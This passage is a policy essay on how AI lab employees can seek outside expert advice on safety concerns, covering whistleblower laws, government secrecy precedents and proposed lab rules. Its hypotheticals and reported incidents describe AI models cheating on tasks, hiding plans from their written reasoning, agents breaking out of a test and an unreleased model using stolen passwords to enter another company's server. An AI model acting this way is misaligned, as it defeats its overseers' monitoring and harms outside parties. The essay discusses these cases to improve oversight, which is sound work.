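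Agencies can defend some unequal treatment, because a former director often knows which facts the government has already released and may have approved their release. But junior authors notice when their superiors ignore a rule, and then have to guess whether it still applies to them. A lab would create the same uncertainty if its executives described future models in interviews while its researchers could not mention them to a scientist who had signed an NDA.

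### When cryptographers volunteered for review

Unlike Snepp, the academic cryptographers who developed new codes in the 1970s had not signed a promise to submit their work. This makes them the closest precedent for private researchers accepting a security review without a legal duty. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, feared that their papers would help foreign governments write better codes or find weaknesses in American ones.

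Relations between the US government and academic cryptographers began badly. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned the organisers of a conference that presenting cryptography papers might break arms export law. The conference went ahead, but professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would defend the speakers if necessary. The government also ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, to keep his encryption device secret or face up to two years in prison. It gave no reasons and lifted the order within months, after protests.

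In 1981 a study group of academics, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer proposed a compromise, which Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, describes:

- Authors would send a paper to the NSA at the same time as they sent it to a journal.
- The agency would reply promptly and explain any changes it wanted, as far as it could.
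- An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
- Nobody would have to take part or follow the advice.

Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge useful in real code systems, and feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one.

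By Wallerstein's count, the NSA had handled about 46 papers by 1982, a substantial share for a field that produced fewer than 100 a year. It found security problems in only two, and both were settled to everyone's satisfaction. Yet Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, wrote that the scheme had failed and quoted a description of it as "all but officially ignored". Pierce gave no count of papers to compare with Wallerstein's.

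The two accounts are partly about different things. The scheme worked for authors who used it and seems to have burdened them little. But it could not give the NSA the certainty it most wanted, that no dangerous breakthrough would escape review. According to Pierce, the agency responded to researchers' reluctance by threatening to enforce restrictive laws, much as Davida had feared.

Earlier voluntary schemes had mixed results too. Pierce notes that American press censorship in the First World War was largely ineffective. A later system worked better in the Second World War, when the government issued a narrow code listing the kinds of military information to withhold. AI labs could adopt similarly narrow rules, since researchers are more likely to respect a ban on sharing model weights and unreleased training methods than one that covers every idea they have at work.

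Wallerstein left open whether the scheme would suit other fields, but listed ways cryptography was unusual. The field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and a government agency that understood their work. Problem papers were also rare. AI safety research involves many more people, and a lab would have trouble finding a reviewer that is as expert as the NSA and has no commercial interest in the answer. Still, the agency did not choose most members of the appeal committee, which is a useful feature that many lab rules lack.

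### When the outsiders hold the secrets

Sometimes the lab itself lacks the clearance needed to test its models. Anthropic wanted to know whether its Claude models could help someone build a nuclear weapon, but it could not test this alone because the relevant facts are classified. In April 2024 the NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet for dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a leading model in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

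After a year of these tests, the NNSA and Anthropic began to build safeguards together. The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might be dangerous. Anthropic used the list to develop a classifier, a program that sorts nuclear conversations into harmless and worrying ones. They tested it on more than 300 artificial prompts, and the NNSA checked its classifications. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that it was 96% accurate. Real users may phrase things differently from the artificial prompts, so it could be less accurate in use.

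The NNSA turned secret knowledge into a list and a set of verdicts that people without clearances could use, so it did not have to teach Anthropic how to build a weapon. Experts who advise AI labs could sometimes do the same with a lab's secrets. For example, a scientist who has read one lab's training records might write a test for hidden reasoning that other labs could run, without revealing which training method made the test necessary.

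Getting safety advice from cleared experts depends on good relations with the government. In June 2026, parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model during a dispute over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply chain risk (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). An appeals court upheld the label in September, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). A dispute over an unrelated matter could also cut labs off from the cleared experts they rely on for safety advice.

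### Is a lab's secrecy like the government's?

Confidential lab information is not protected by the same authority as classified information, though labs sometimes seem to treat the two alike. Congress and the president set the rules for classification, and someone who leaks defence secrets can go to prison. A lab's rules come mostly from contracts that it wrote itself. The government also uses contracts to protect secrets, and its case against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, relied on an agreement he had signed. But that agreement was with a public agency that answers to elected officials.

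Classification also has limits that a lab's contracts usually lack. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. People authorised to hold a secret may challenge its classification, and an interagency panel can overrule the agency that classified it. Inspectors general and congressional committees can examine secret programmes. Many officials complain of overclassification, so these checks don't work very well. A lab that has none of them, and that rules on its own accusations against employees, should expect people to trust its secrecy less.

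If labs copied the government's system, they could wait months for a reviewer's clearance. They would also exclude many leading AI researchers, because the US government normally grants clearances only to its own citizens. Labs could instead borrow only the parts that make criticism easier, such as vetting reviewers in advance and having them report to someone above the manager.

The government could also impose secrecy on private AI research. It already has this power in a few areas. Pierce describes the rule that information about atomic weapons is "born classified", even if a private citizen works it out without government help. Another law lets the government keep some patent applications secret. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), by the House Committee on Government Operations, examined both powers alongside the dispute over cryptography.

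Technology companies already supply some of the infrastructure for classified computing. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system set up with Amazon Web Services for nuclear weapons information classified up to Secret. The system stores government secrets but does not make any lab's research classified. If the government did classify the result on the cheating model, the researcher's manager could no longer approve sending it to a university scientist. The scientist would need a clearance, and an official would have to agree that the scientist needed to know the result. Emailing it without approval, which might now get the researcher fired, could become a crime.

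## What the law protects

Several laws let employees reveal confidential information to particular people, whatever confidentiality agreement they have signed. This section describes those laws and is not legal advice.

Most whistleblower laws are meant for people who already believe something is wrong and want to report it. They rarely protect an employee who asks an independent scientist to help find out whether anything is wrong.

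| Law | Who may receive the information | What it must concern | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defend Trade Secrets Act** (US) | Government officials and attorneys, in confidence; courts, under seal | A suspected violation of law | No liability under trade secret law |
| **SB 53** (California) | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, superiors, some colleagues | A catastrophic danger, or a violation of the state's AI safety law | No retaliation, and no contract may prevent the report |
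| **Labor Code 1102.5** (California) | Government agencies, superiors, colleagues who can investigate | A violation of law | No retaliation, but not for trade secrets |
| **National Labor Relations Act** (US) | Colleagues, unions and often other outsiders | Pay and working conditions | No retaliation against employees who act together |
| **SEC Rule 21F-17** (US) | Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission | A possible violation of securities law | Nobody may impede the report |
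| **Whistleblower Directive** (EU) | Internal channels and authorities; the public in limited cases | Breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act | No retaliation, and no liability for a necessary disclosure |
| **Labor Law 740** (New York) | Superiors and public bodies | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | No retaliation |

### Trade secrets and the Defend Trade Secrets Act

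The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue in federal court over stolen secrets, but it also gives some people immunity. Under section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, a person is not liable under federal or state trade secret law for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney if they do so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

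The immunity covers contractors and consultants as well as employees. According to a summary by the legal website PolicyRisk, employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements, and an employer that doesn't cannot collect extra damages or legal fees from the employee. The immunity does not excuse obtaining documents by unauthorised means.

The text does not mention dismissal or breach of contract, so a lab that cannot sue over a trade secret may still try to fire the person who revealed it. That person needs a separate law against retaliation.

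The purpose requirement is also a problem for the researcher with the cheating model. It isn't illegal for a model's written reasoning to become less informative, so asking an attorney only whether the confidentiality agreement allows a call to METR doesn't clearly count as reporting or investigating a violation. The risk is small because attorneys must keep what they hear secret, and the researcher can avoid it by leaving the training method out of the first conversation.

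### California's SB 53

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in a June 2024 open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites the letter in arguing for a federal law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills the gap.

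California law forbids developers of the most capable AI models from preventing or punishing certain reports by "covered employees". The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the state's AI safety law, or that a catastrophic risk from its work puts the public in "specific and substantial danger".

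A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as damage. The incident must also involve a model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
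- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

Covered employees are those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The researcher with the cheating model probably qualifies, but an engineer on a product team who only hears about the result probably does not. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the category ambiguous. It notes that other employees are still protected when they report violations of SB 53, but not when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

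Late amendments narrowed the law. They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. One advocate of broader rules complained that the legislature had "winnowed down" the protections to certain people and certain threats, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Other safety groups told the outlet that states should be cautious because too much mandatory transparency could hold back leading developers.

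Employees who are unsure whether they can meet the danger requirement have the weakest claim to protection, even though they most need advice. The researcher knows that the model cheats and that its plans no longer appear in its reasoning, but needs an expert's help to find the cause, which determines whether this could lead to a catastrophe. The researcher may already have enough evidence, because reasonable cause requires much less than proof.

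Researchers may find it easier to report a violation than a danger. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and fines them up to $1 million for failing to follow it. If a lab's framework promises a check of every model's written reasoning before release and a manager decides to skip the check, a researcher can report that without estimating how many people the model might harm.

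### SB 53's internal channel and remedies

Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The developer must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains that the developer does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

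The researcher could use this channel to ask the lab to consult METR, but the lab would not have to agree. If the lab plans to release the model in three weeks, the first monthly update could arrive after the release. Anonymity would also offer little protection if only two people had seen the test result.

A dismissed employee has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The lab must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway, for legitimate and independent reasons. A court can temporarily block the lab's action and must consider whether other employees would otherwise be afraid to report.

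However, the court's order cannot stop a lab from disciplining someone for unrelated conduct. Suppose the researcher reports the model to the Attorney General on Monday and emails the same memo to a university scientist on Tuesday. The law protects the report, but the email gives the lab a separate reason to fire the researcher. A court might suspect the lab was using the email as an excuse, but the researcher would have been much safer not sending it.

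### General labour law

California's older whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of law, either to the government or to someone at work with authority to deal with it. An employer that retaliates can face a fine of up to $10,000, according to the legal reference site Legalfina. But the section does not protect the disclosure of trade secrets. SB 53 has no such exclusion, which is one reason it matters who counts as a covered employee under that law.

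Retaliation is hard to prove, so California has somewhat eased the burden on employees. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) cites a state supreme court ruling that employees need only show that their whistleblowing contributed to the employer's action against them. CalCPA's *Don't Labor Under New Laws* (2024) explains that under SB 497, courts presume retaliation if the employer disciplines someone within 90 days of certain protected activity. The employer can rebut the presumption by giving a legitimate reason.

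The federal National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together to improve their pay or working conditions, sometimes even when they complain to the press. It excludes supervisors. Researchers who jointly complained that they could be fired under unclear rules would have a reasonable claim to its protection. They would find it much harder to present a description of how the lab trains a model as a complaint about working conditions.

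### Securities law

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from telling the commission's staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies, because they sell shares to investors.

In 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the SEC that the company's severance and non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). They asked the agency to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs*. The SEC would not say whether it had received a complaint.

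Securities law becomes more useful to employees when a lab goes public. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies who report suspected shareholder fraud to a federal agency, Congress or a superior. A public company also tells investors far more about its risks, so a hidden safety problem is more likely to make one of its statements misleading. If a lab told investors that it could monitor all its models while its own tests showed that it couldn't, a researcher could take the test results to the SEC. The SEC could investigate the statement, but it isn't where a researcher would get help finding out what is wrong with the model.

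### Europe

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people, including contractors and job applicants, who learn of a breach of certain EU laws through their work and report it. Article 87 of the AI Act extends this protection to reports of breaches of that Act from 2 August 2026.

An employee in the EU can report internally or go straight to an authority, such as the Commission's AI Office, which has an anonymous reporting tool. The employee needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach. A disclosure that meets the directive's conditions is lawful even if it contains trade secrets.

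The directive also protects people who go public when authorities have failed to act on a report, or when there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. A researcher in Dublin who fears an imminent danger may therefore have a right to tell a newspaper, but has no clear right to consult one scientist in private. The directive requires countries to make independent advice available to whistleblowers, but that advice covers procedures and rights, not technical questions such as what causes a model's deceptive behavior.

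British law comes closer to protecting a consultation, which matters because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker can sometimes disclose a danger or a breach of law to almost anyone. The worker must reasonably believe the information is substantially true and must not be acting for personal gain. They must also usually have raised the matter already, or reasonably fear reprisals or a cover-up. A tribunal must then find the disclosure reasonable, taking into account who received it. Disclosure to a discreet expert would be easier to defend than disclosure to a reporter, but the tribunal would rule only after the researcher had lost the job.

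### Pending bills and New York

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who tell regulators, law enforcement, Congress or their superiors about AI security lapses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. It was still a proposal in August 2026, when Sayidali and her co-authors urged Congress to widen it. The bill would fill several gaps in SB 53, but it would not cover disclosures to independent scientists.

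Other federal bills could weaken existing protections. A House draft from June 2026 would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A September draft in the Senate would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). SB 53 gives way to federal law by its own terms, so its whistleblower rules would be at risk unless Congress made an exception. General labour laws such as section 1102.5 would probably survive.

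New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for the most capable models that takes effect in January 2027, has no whistleblower section. Employees in New York rely on Labor Law 740, which is in some ways broader than SB 53. It covers contractors, and the danger reported does not have to be illegal or catastrophic. In most cases, workers must try to tell the employer before going to a public body.

### One memo, four recipients

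Suppose the researcher works in California, is a covered employee and reasonably believes that releasing the cheating model in three weeks would violate the lab's published framework. The two-page memo names the model, gives the test results and describes the suspected training method. The lab has not agreed to let anyone outside see the memo.

| Recipient | Legal protection | What the lab could do | Help the researcher could expect |
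|---|---|---|---|
| **An attorney** | Trade secret immunity, if the purpose is to report or investigate the violation | Try to dismiss the researcher or claim breach of contract, though a court may well reject this | Advice on rights and on how to report |
| **The state Attorney General** | SB 53, plus trade secret immunity | Very little that is lawful | An investigation, perhaps after the release |
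| **An outside assessor** | None from these laws; only a contract or the lab's permission | Dismiss the researcher and sue | Probably a diagnosis |
| **A friend at another lab** | None | Dismiss the researcher, sue, and perhaps sue the friend's employer | Perhaps a diagnosis |

The law gives the strongest protection to disclosures made to the people least likely to know why the model's reasoning changed. An attorney could hire a scientist to help understand the memo, and American courts sometimes extend attorney-client privilege to experts whom a lawyer needs to give legal advice. But privilege mainly keeps the conversation out of evidence. The trade secret immunity covers giving a secret "to an attorney", and it is unclear whether it also covers the attorney passing the memo to a scientist.

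The Attorney General's office is a safer place to send the memo than its public role might suggest. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law, and from 2027 the office will publish only anonymised totals. The researcher could also try a federal agency with its own technical staff, such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The scientists there are government officials, so talking to them may be the closest thing in American law to a protected conversation with an expert. The researcher would still have to be making a report, though, and the agency might not offer an opinion in return.

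Sending the memo to METR is safe only if a contract covers it. The researcher might argue that sending it there was a way of reaching the government, since the immunity allows disclosures to officials "either directly or indirectly". That argument might work if the researcher had asked METR to forward the memo to the Attorney General, but not if the researcher wanted METR's advice.

The friend at a competing lab is the worst choice, even though the friend may be as expert and discreet as METR's staff. The memo would give a competitor a training method, and the friend's employer could face a lawsuit if anything similar later appeared in its models. Criminal trade secret theft requires intent to economically benefit someone other than the owner, so a sincere request for advice is probably not a crime. But the researcher might have trouble convincing a prosecutor that the request was sincere,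 especially if the friend's lab later offered the researcher a job.

### Inquiries after the 2026 dismissals

Twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October about the three researchers OpenAI had dismissed, asking for answers by 13 November. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, they called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. OpenAI had no legal duty to answer the letter.

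According to the letter, OpenAI reportedly fired the three after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the research organisation Redwood Research. The three say they never shared confidential information outside the company. If they did share any with Greenblatt, the laws above would probably not have protected that disclosure, because he was not an official, attorney or colleague. They would have a better claim if they could show that OpenAI fired them for raising concerns with managers.

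The letter also mentions two other employees who warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. SB 53 protects warnings to executives, but the two would have needed to be covered employees with reasonable cause to believe that the gap in monitoring posed a catastrophic danger or violated the law.

California's inquiries concern OpenAI's security incidents, not the dismissals. The state subpoenaed the company in September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sued in November, alleging that OpenAI had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, as the department announced in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Because the state itself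 alleges unlawful conduct, employees with relevant evidence can more easily show that they are reporting a suspected violation, but the suit doesn't help someone who takes the same evidence to a scientist.

### Should the law protect asking an expert?

The best argument for such a protection is that it would make the existing ones work better. Under whistleblower laws, employees are expected to have reasonable grounds for their fears, and an expert can supply those grounds or show that the fears are mistaken. Without advice, an employee may send the Attorney General a false alarm or keep quiet about a real danger. Congress accepted similar reasoning when it extended trade secret immunity to cover disclosures to attorneys. People often need legal advice before they report, and those with concerns about AI models may need technical advice just as much.

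The 2024 open letter asked companies to let employees raise concerns anonymously with their boards, regulators and a suitable independent organisation with relevant expertise. A private conversation with such an organisation would usually expose less confidential information than the public disclosures that European law already permits.

Labs have serious objections to a broad right to consult outside experts. Attorneys can lose their licences for revealing a client's secrets, and federal officials can go to prison for revealing a company's, but a scientist is usually bound only by a promise and may advise a rival the following week. The right would also be easy to abuse. An engineer about to join a competitor could send it a training method and call this a safety consultation, and someone who expected to be fired for poor work could email a professor so they could claim retaliation later.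 Spies could pose as experts, and a lab could not vet them if it never learned their names.

These objections rule out a right to consult anyone the employee considers qualified, but they are much weaker against a narrow protection. The law could let covered employees show test results and incident records, but not model weights, working attacks or customer data, to scientists vetted by a public body. The scientists would be legally bound to secrecy and could not work for a competing lab. Training methods are the hardest case, because they are often both the most valuable secret in the memo and the most likely explanation of the problem. The law could require the scientist to request them through the public body, which would decide whether the danger justified revealing them.

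## Rules for employees and labs, tested on hard cases

Labs could let their employees consult experts just by changing their own policies, without waiting for a new law. AI workers have been asking for something like this since 2024.

### The Right to Warn principles

The open letter from current and former lab employees in June 2024 was titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. The letter asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

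1. The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by blocking financial benefits the critic has already earned.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let employees raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property stay protected.
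4. It will not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The first principle came from recent experience. Sayidali and colleagues recount that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage.

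The third principle comes closest to permitting consultation, since METR could be the independent organisation. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, another signatory, distinguishes trade secrets, which would help a competitor replicate a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions. Under that distinction, the researcher with the cheating model could tell METR that the model's plans have disappeared from its written reasoning, but not how the lab trained it.

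The fourth principle drew the strongest objections. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, replied on social media that it would in effect let safety staff disclose whatever they judged necessary, and that product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive discussions. Amanda Askell of Anthropic answered that colleagues brought her into launch discussions knowing she might delay the launch. But she was describing objections made inside the company, which threaten a product team much less than disclosures to outsiders.

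Achiam's objection is partly unfair, because the signatories accept that employees should first use an anonymous process if an adequate one exists. But they don't say who decides whether a process is adequate, and the exception is very wide if each employee decides and nearly worthless if the company does.

OpenAI responded that rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to its anonymous hotline and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The signatories had asked for an independent organisation, and neither the hotline nor the committee was one.

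### What labs have published

Few labs publish their rules on raising concerns. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI linked to a public policy, xAI and Anthropic said theirs were not public, and the Chinese lab Z.ai preferred not to answer. Anthropic has since published a policy on suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing dangerous capabilities. AIWI notes that outside evaluators also seem able to use the policy on breaches.

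OpenAI expanded its policy on raising concerns from three pages to 13 in January 2026. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive from any leading lab and finds that it at least partly addresses eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. AIWI also praises its deadlines of two business days to acknowledge a report and 30 days to give an update. But OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) sets those deadlines for misconduct reports and sets none for AI safety concerns.

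When someone raises a safety concern, the Compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. This is a sensible way to handle disagreements between experts, but the researcher could complete the process without anyone deciding whether METR may see the test results. AIWI also found no way to appeal.

### How the nuclear regulator handles dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has a formal procedure for employees who think it is making a safety mistake. The employee submits a written "differing professional opinion". A panel examines it, normally with three members, one of them chosen from a list the employee proposes. A senior manager reads the panel's report and decides. The employee can appeal, usually to the agency's most senior staff official, and can ask the agency to publish the file.

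In July 2013 Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure to argue that the plant should shut down until its operator showed that important equipment could withstand earthquakes on newly discovered faults. The agency rejected his argument in May 2014 and his appeal that September. He got a reasoned answer, but it took 14 months, and the plant kept running.

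An earlier case took much longer. In the early 1990s Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, warned that the agency was underestimating the danger from cracked tubes in steam generators. A tube failed at the Indian Point plant in New York in 2000. In 2001, a group from the agency's independent advisory committee found merit in several of his points and called for more research, though it did not recommend scrapping the repair rules he had criticised.

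An internal NRC study of reprisal reported that some staff believed raising differing views had hurt their careers. The evidence shows that employees can have a right to a written answer and an appeal, yet still wait too long for an answer or be afraid to use that right. A lab that plans to release a model in three weeks would need a much faster version of the procedure. The evidence doesn't show how often the procedure prevents mistakes, because an opinion that quickly changes a manager's mind attracts little attention.

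### Six questions for the employee

An employee who wants outside advice could ask six questions in order. Each comes from an existing practice.

| Question | Where it comes from | What the researcher with the cheating model would do |
|---|---|---|
| **Can I ask without revealing the secret?** | Lawyers and psychologists consulting colleagues | Ask what can make plans disappear from a model's written reasoning |
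| **Is there an authorised channel?** | Contracts with outside assessors | Check whether the lab has approved them to discuss this model with Apollo or METR |
| **What is the least I must reveal?** | The psychologists' ethics code, and early warnings about software flaws | Offer the test results and one fact about training, but not the model's name |
| **Who can approve this, and by when?** | Prepublication review and disclosure deadlines | Ask the manager for a written answer within two working days |
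| **What record will there be?** | OpenAI's procedure for reporting flaws in other companies' software | Save the request, the approval and the exact text sent |
| **Where does a refusal go next?** | Software coordinators, the NRC's appeals and whistleblower laws | Appeal inside the lab, or report to an authority if the law covers the danger |

The first two questions take a few minutes and often make the rest unnecessary. An employee can talk to a lawyer at any stage. They should skip the list if another organisation is already in danger and needs a warning.

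An employee should not treat a manager's silence as approval. A message such as "I'll send this on Friday unless you object" leaves the same uncertainty as relying on custom, because the manager may not have read it.

Keeping a record of an approval can be difficult for a researcher. OpenAI lists taking documents outside its IT systems as a form of theft unless the law protects it, so a researcher who forwards the approval to a personal account may commit a new violation. But a researcher who stores it only at work will lose access to it if dismissed. Whoever approves a request should therefore send a copy of the approval to an office outside the management chain, where the researcher and the lab could both consult it in a dispute.

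### Five duties for the lab

Employees can follow these steps only if the lab has prepared for them. First, the lab should write down its limits on sharing. A page would be enough for most purposes. The lab could forbid sharing model weights, working attacks and customer data, require approval for sharing unreleased test results and training methods, and allow abstract questions and discussion of published work. It would have to keep the page up to date. No list can cover everything, and employees may assume that whatever it omits is allowed. The lab can prevent this by requiring approval for anything not on the list.

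Second, the lab should name an approver and a deputy, and give them a deadline. If 200 researchers each sent one request a month and each took 45 minutes to review, the work would fill roughly one full-time job. A deadline might therefore lead a rushed approver to refuse anything difficult. Requiring a reason for each refusal would help, as would sending overdue requests to someone more senior. Approving overdue requests automatically would put more pressure on the lab to respond, but it is too risky for training methods, because something valuable could be released while the approver was off sick for a week.

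Third, the lab should clear some experts in advance. They would sign an NDA and disclose their other clients before anyone needed them, so the researcher could get an answer the same week. The lab would have to pay for vetting and perhaps for the experts' time. Critics could fairly object that the lab would choose people who rarely cause trouble. It could address this by letting employees nominate some of the experts, an idea drawn from the NRC's panels. The lab could still reject a nominee over a conflict of interest, but it should have to explain why.

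The fourth duty is to allow an appeal outside the reporting line. The reviewer could be an ombudsman who reports to the board, with a technical adviser who does not work on the model. This would take up senior people's time and could delay a release. Managers may also object that the reviewer knows less about the project than they do and won't have to deal with a leak. That is a good reason for the reviewer to hear from them, but not a good reason to let the manager responsible for the release date make the final decision. The lab could also publish the number of requests, refusals and appeals each year. AIWI found no commitment to monitor how well OpenAI's system works.

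Finally, a lab should not punish people who act in good faith under unclear rules. Until it has written the clear rules that Korbak and colleagues asked for, it should respond to an honest misjudgement by clarifying the rule. Some careless people will escape discipline as a result, and the obvious objection is that everyone accused of a breach will say the rule was unclear.

Aviation has a workable answer to that objection. American pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential NASA programme can usually avoid a fine or suspension. Crimes and accidents don't qualify. A lab could similarly protect employees who reported their mistake promptly, kept a record and shared nothing on the forbidden list. That rule would have protected Jasmine Wang if her account of the executive's email is accurate.

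### Case 1: a statistical question

A researcher tests two versions of a model on ten tasks, ten times each. The old version cheats in 45 of its 100 runs and the new one in 60. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time. But a model that cheats on a task once tends to cheat on it again, so the runs are not independent. The researcher wants a statistician's help.

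With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, 100 runs contain about as much information as 18 independent ones:

100 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 18

Chance would then produce a 15-point gap more than a third of the time. The statistician might suggest comparing the versions task by task, or adding new tasks instead of repeating the same ones.

The researcher can ask all of this without mentioning AI, by describing two machines in a factory, with ten parts from each of ten batches, and changing the numbers. The practice of professional consultation clearly supports asking this way. The rules for vulnerability disclosure have little bearing on the case, because nobody outside the lab needs to fix anything. The question also gives a spy no facts about the lab to combine with others, which is the risk a classification officer might worry about.

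The researcher should ask without seeking approval, because the question would reveal nothing to a reader who knows where the researcher works. Requiring approval would waste the approver's time and teach employees to ignore the rule. A broad confidentiality agreement might technically cover even this question, so the lab's written limits should expressly allow it.

### Case 2: an assessor asks for more than the contract covers

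An assessor is investigating why a lab's agents broke out of a test. The contract covers the agents' logs and the monitoring system. The assessor asks the lab's contact person whether the next model uses the same training technique. The contact person knows it does, and thinks the assessor is right to ask.

The reasoning behind vulnerability disclosure supports answering, because the next model may have the same flaw and the lab can still fix it before release. A lawyer consulting a colleague could share information if the client's purpose implied permission, but not if the client had expressly ruled it out. Under the rules for classified work, approval to see one set of secrets would not let the investigator see another, so whoever controls the information about the next model would have to agree to share it.

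The contact person should ask the lab before answering, because a short delay does little harm. According to ABC News, METR's report on the July break-in at Hugging Face came out in late August, so an investigation of that kind can usually wait two days for an answer. The contact person should say, "That's outside what I can discuss, so I'll ask and reply by Thursday." They should use the same words for every question outside the scope, because using them only for sensitive subjects would reveal which subjects are sensitive. If the lab refuses to widen the scope, the assessor should be free to report that.

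Reasonable people disagree about whether contact people should have to ask before answering an assessor's questions, because nobody can list in advance every useful question for what OpenAI calls open-ended testing. A lab could let them answer anything relevant unless the contract forbids it. That would produce better investigations but more accidental disclosures. It makes most sense when the assessor works on the lab's computers and the lab can redact the report. Asking first is safer on a phone call with someone outside the building.

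If the contact person has already answered, they should tell the approver the same day. The lab should then improve the contract rather than dismiss them, unless the contract or the lab's written limits clearly ruled out the subject.

### Case 3: an unreleased model enters another company's systems

An engineer finds records showing that an unreleased model used stolen passwords to enter another company's server two weeks ago. The lab's executives want to finish their own investigation before they tell anyone.

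Such delays have happened at OpenAI. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the company took a week to realise that its models were behind the Hugging Face break-in, and by then Hugging Face had made the attack public. Koch and two co-authors (2026) write in an opinion piece, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, that OpenAI kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Both sources are critics of OpenAI, but Sam Altman conceded that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

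Under the norms of vulnerability disclosure, the engineer should warn the affected company at once. Someone trained in confidential consultation would first want the lab's consent, since the incident is the lab's secret. In classified work, the engineer would report to superiors or an inspector general, who would decide what outsiders may know. Intelligence agencies can also warn people who lack the right clearance by writing a "tear line" version of a report, which leaves out sources and methods but includes what the reader should do.

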